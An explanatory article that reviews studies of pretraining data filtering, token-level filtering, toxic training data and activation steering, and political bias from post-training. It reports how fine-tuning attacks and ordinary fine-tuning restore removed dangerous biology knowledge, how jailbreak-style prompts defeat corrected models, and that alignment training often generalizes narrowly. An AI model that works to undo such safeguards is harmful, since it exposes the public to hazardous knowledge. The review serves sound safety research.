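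The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, most of it from DCLM. Their filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier could then select which of the remaining documents to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia chips.

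The strictest version used no classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. This must have deleted many harmless pages, as C4's word list did, but the researchers saw no drop in performance on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning the material more than ten times as long as models that had learned it and then received corrective training. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so a determined attacker could train them on more. The filtered models could also use the dangerous information if a person or a search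 tool put it in the prompt.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used a classifier to find medical tokens, then either hid these tokens behind a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them. An article on farming that mentions salmonella once could keep everything else. A similar filter could have hidden the word "sex" on the town clerk's page and kept the marriage advice.

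The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Deleting whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. If computing power grows with the square of model size, as it does under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model used about 870 times less than the largest. The 7,000 figure therefore probably comes from extending the trend beyond the models that were trained. Still, hiding tokens was clearly more effective than deleting documents at every size, and it damaged knowledge of biology less for the same loss of medical knowledge.

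The token-filtered model was also harder to retrain. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it needed 13 times as much medical text as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a form of corrective training. But filtering depends on accurate labels, and it became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a few wrong ones.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

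These results suggest removing bad text early. For toxicity, however, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. Across these versions, the amount of C4 stayed the same while 4chan's share of the data rose from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice.

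They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, many of which attack minorities.

| Correction | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
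| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the other model at first, but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering made it considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is the more useful comparison because it made both models only slightly worse at this. Steering began to work less well when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

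Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those lists. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Steering moves the list h a distance k away from the toxic direction v:

h′ = h − kv

Subtracting k times the toxicity direction v also shifts any other concept with direction u by −k(v · u), if both directions have length 1. When v · u is 0.8, the other concept moves 80% as far as toxicity does and the model may lose something useful, but the side effect is small when v · u is 0.1.

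In a tiny artificial model, a rare pattern's direction overlapped less with the others once the pattern became more common in training. For Olmo-1B, the evidence is only indirect. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal numbers recognised toxic text slightly better when the model's training data included 4chan, by about one percentage point on average. Less overlap is a plausible explanation for this improvement, but the experiment does not show that it was the cause.

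The study also reports that strong steering left the 4chan model less vulnerable than the C4 model to prompts designed to defeat its training. The prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model. With 200 prompts per model, that difference could be due to chance.

### When each approach works

O'Brien and colleagues think the difference depends on what the filter targets. A model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory method, and only a small share of documents contain them, but it can be rude using ordinary words that occur everywhere. They also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text.

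Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation, based on training models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens hidden learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing medical questions about twice as often. In their account, it only had to tell unfamiliar material from familiar. A model trained without insults still knows the words used in them, and must work out when they are insulting, which is harder without examples. Even for medicine, the filtering method mattered, as the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

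Both results can therefore be true if the unwanted material is specialised knowledge in one case and a way of using common words in the other. The experiments also had different goals. Li and colleagues wanted a model that behaves well after its developer corrects it, while O'Brien and colleagues wanted one that stays safe when someone tries to undo the correction. Both used models that are small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might learn dangerous facts from the few documents that a filter misses.

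Political lean seems closer to toxicity than to medicine. It appears in the choice of subjects and words across many kinds of pages, so a list of technical terms would not find it. Removing all political text might leave a model unable to recognise a slanted argument. A specific false claim, such as an invented story about a Ukrainian official, is more like a laboratory fact, and deleting the few pages that contain it might work well. Neither study tested political text, so this is an inference.

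### The argument that post-training matters more

Some of this evidence suggests that the training text matters less than what developers do afterwards. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding a large amount of 4chan text raised the toxicity score by 8 points, while preference training on the same model lowered it by 22. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude trained other models to do better on tests of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and privacy violations. Claude improved the results for all ten without reducing the models' abilities.

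Post-training can also introduce bias. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements also preferred left-leaning ones, even after the researchers removed openly political examples. Differences in writing style did not explain most of this. However, some of these reward models started from Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, so part of the bias may have come from pretraining.

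Comparisons of finished models give mixed evidence. *Large Means Left* (2025) found a left lean in every model it tested, including China's DeepSeek R1, and a stronger one in more powerful models. Similar web text could explain why models from different countries lean the same way. But Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that on US governance and foreign policy, the answers depended more on where a model came from than on the language of the question. Developers in different countries choose both their training text and their post-training, so this result cannot separate the effects of the two.

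The main weakness of post-training is that a correction may not carry over to situations unlike those it covered. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a developer's summary of its experience with model behaviour in general, not a measurement of political lean, but it fits the finding that chatbots describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. It also means that good results on ten sets of tests may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

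The same problem appeared in an older experiment, where Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on non-toxic text and some prompts still led it to produce toxic text. They asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" what it learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model can also undo a correction by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. The models that had learned the dangerous biology and then received corrective training soon began answering questions about it again, while the models that had never learned it did not.
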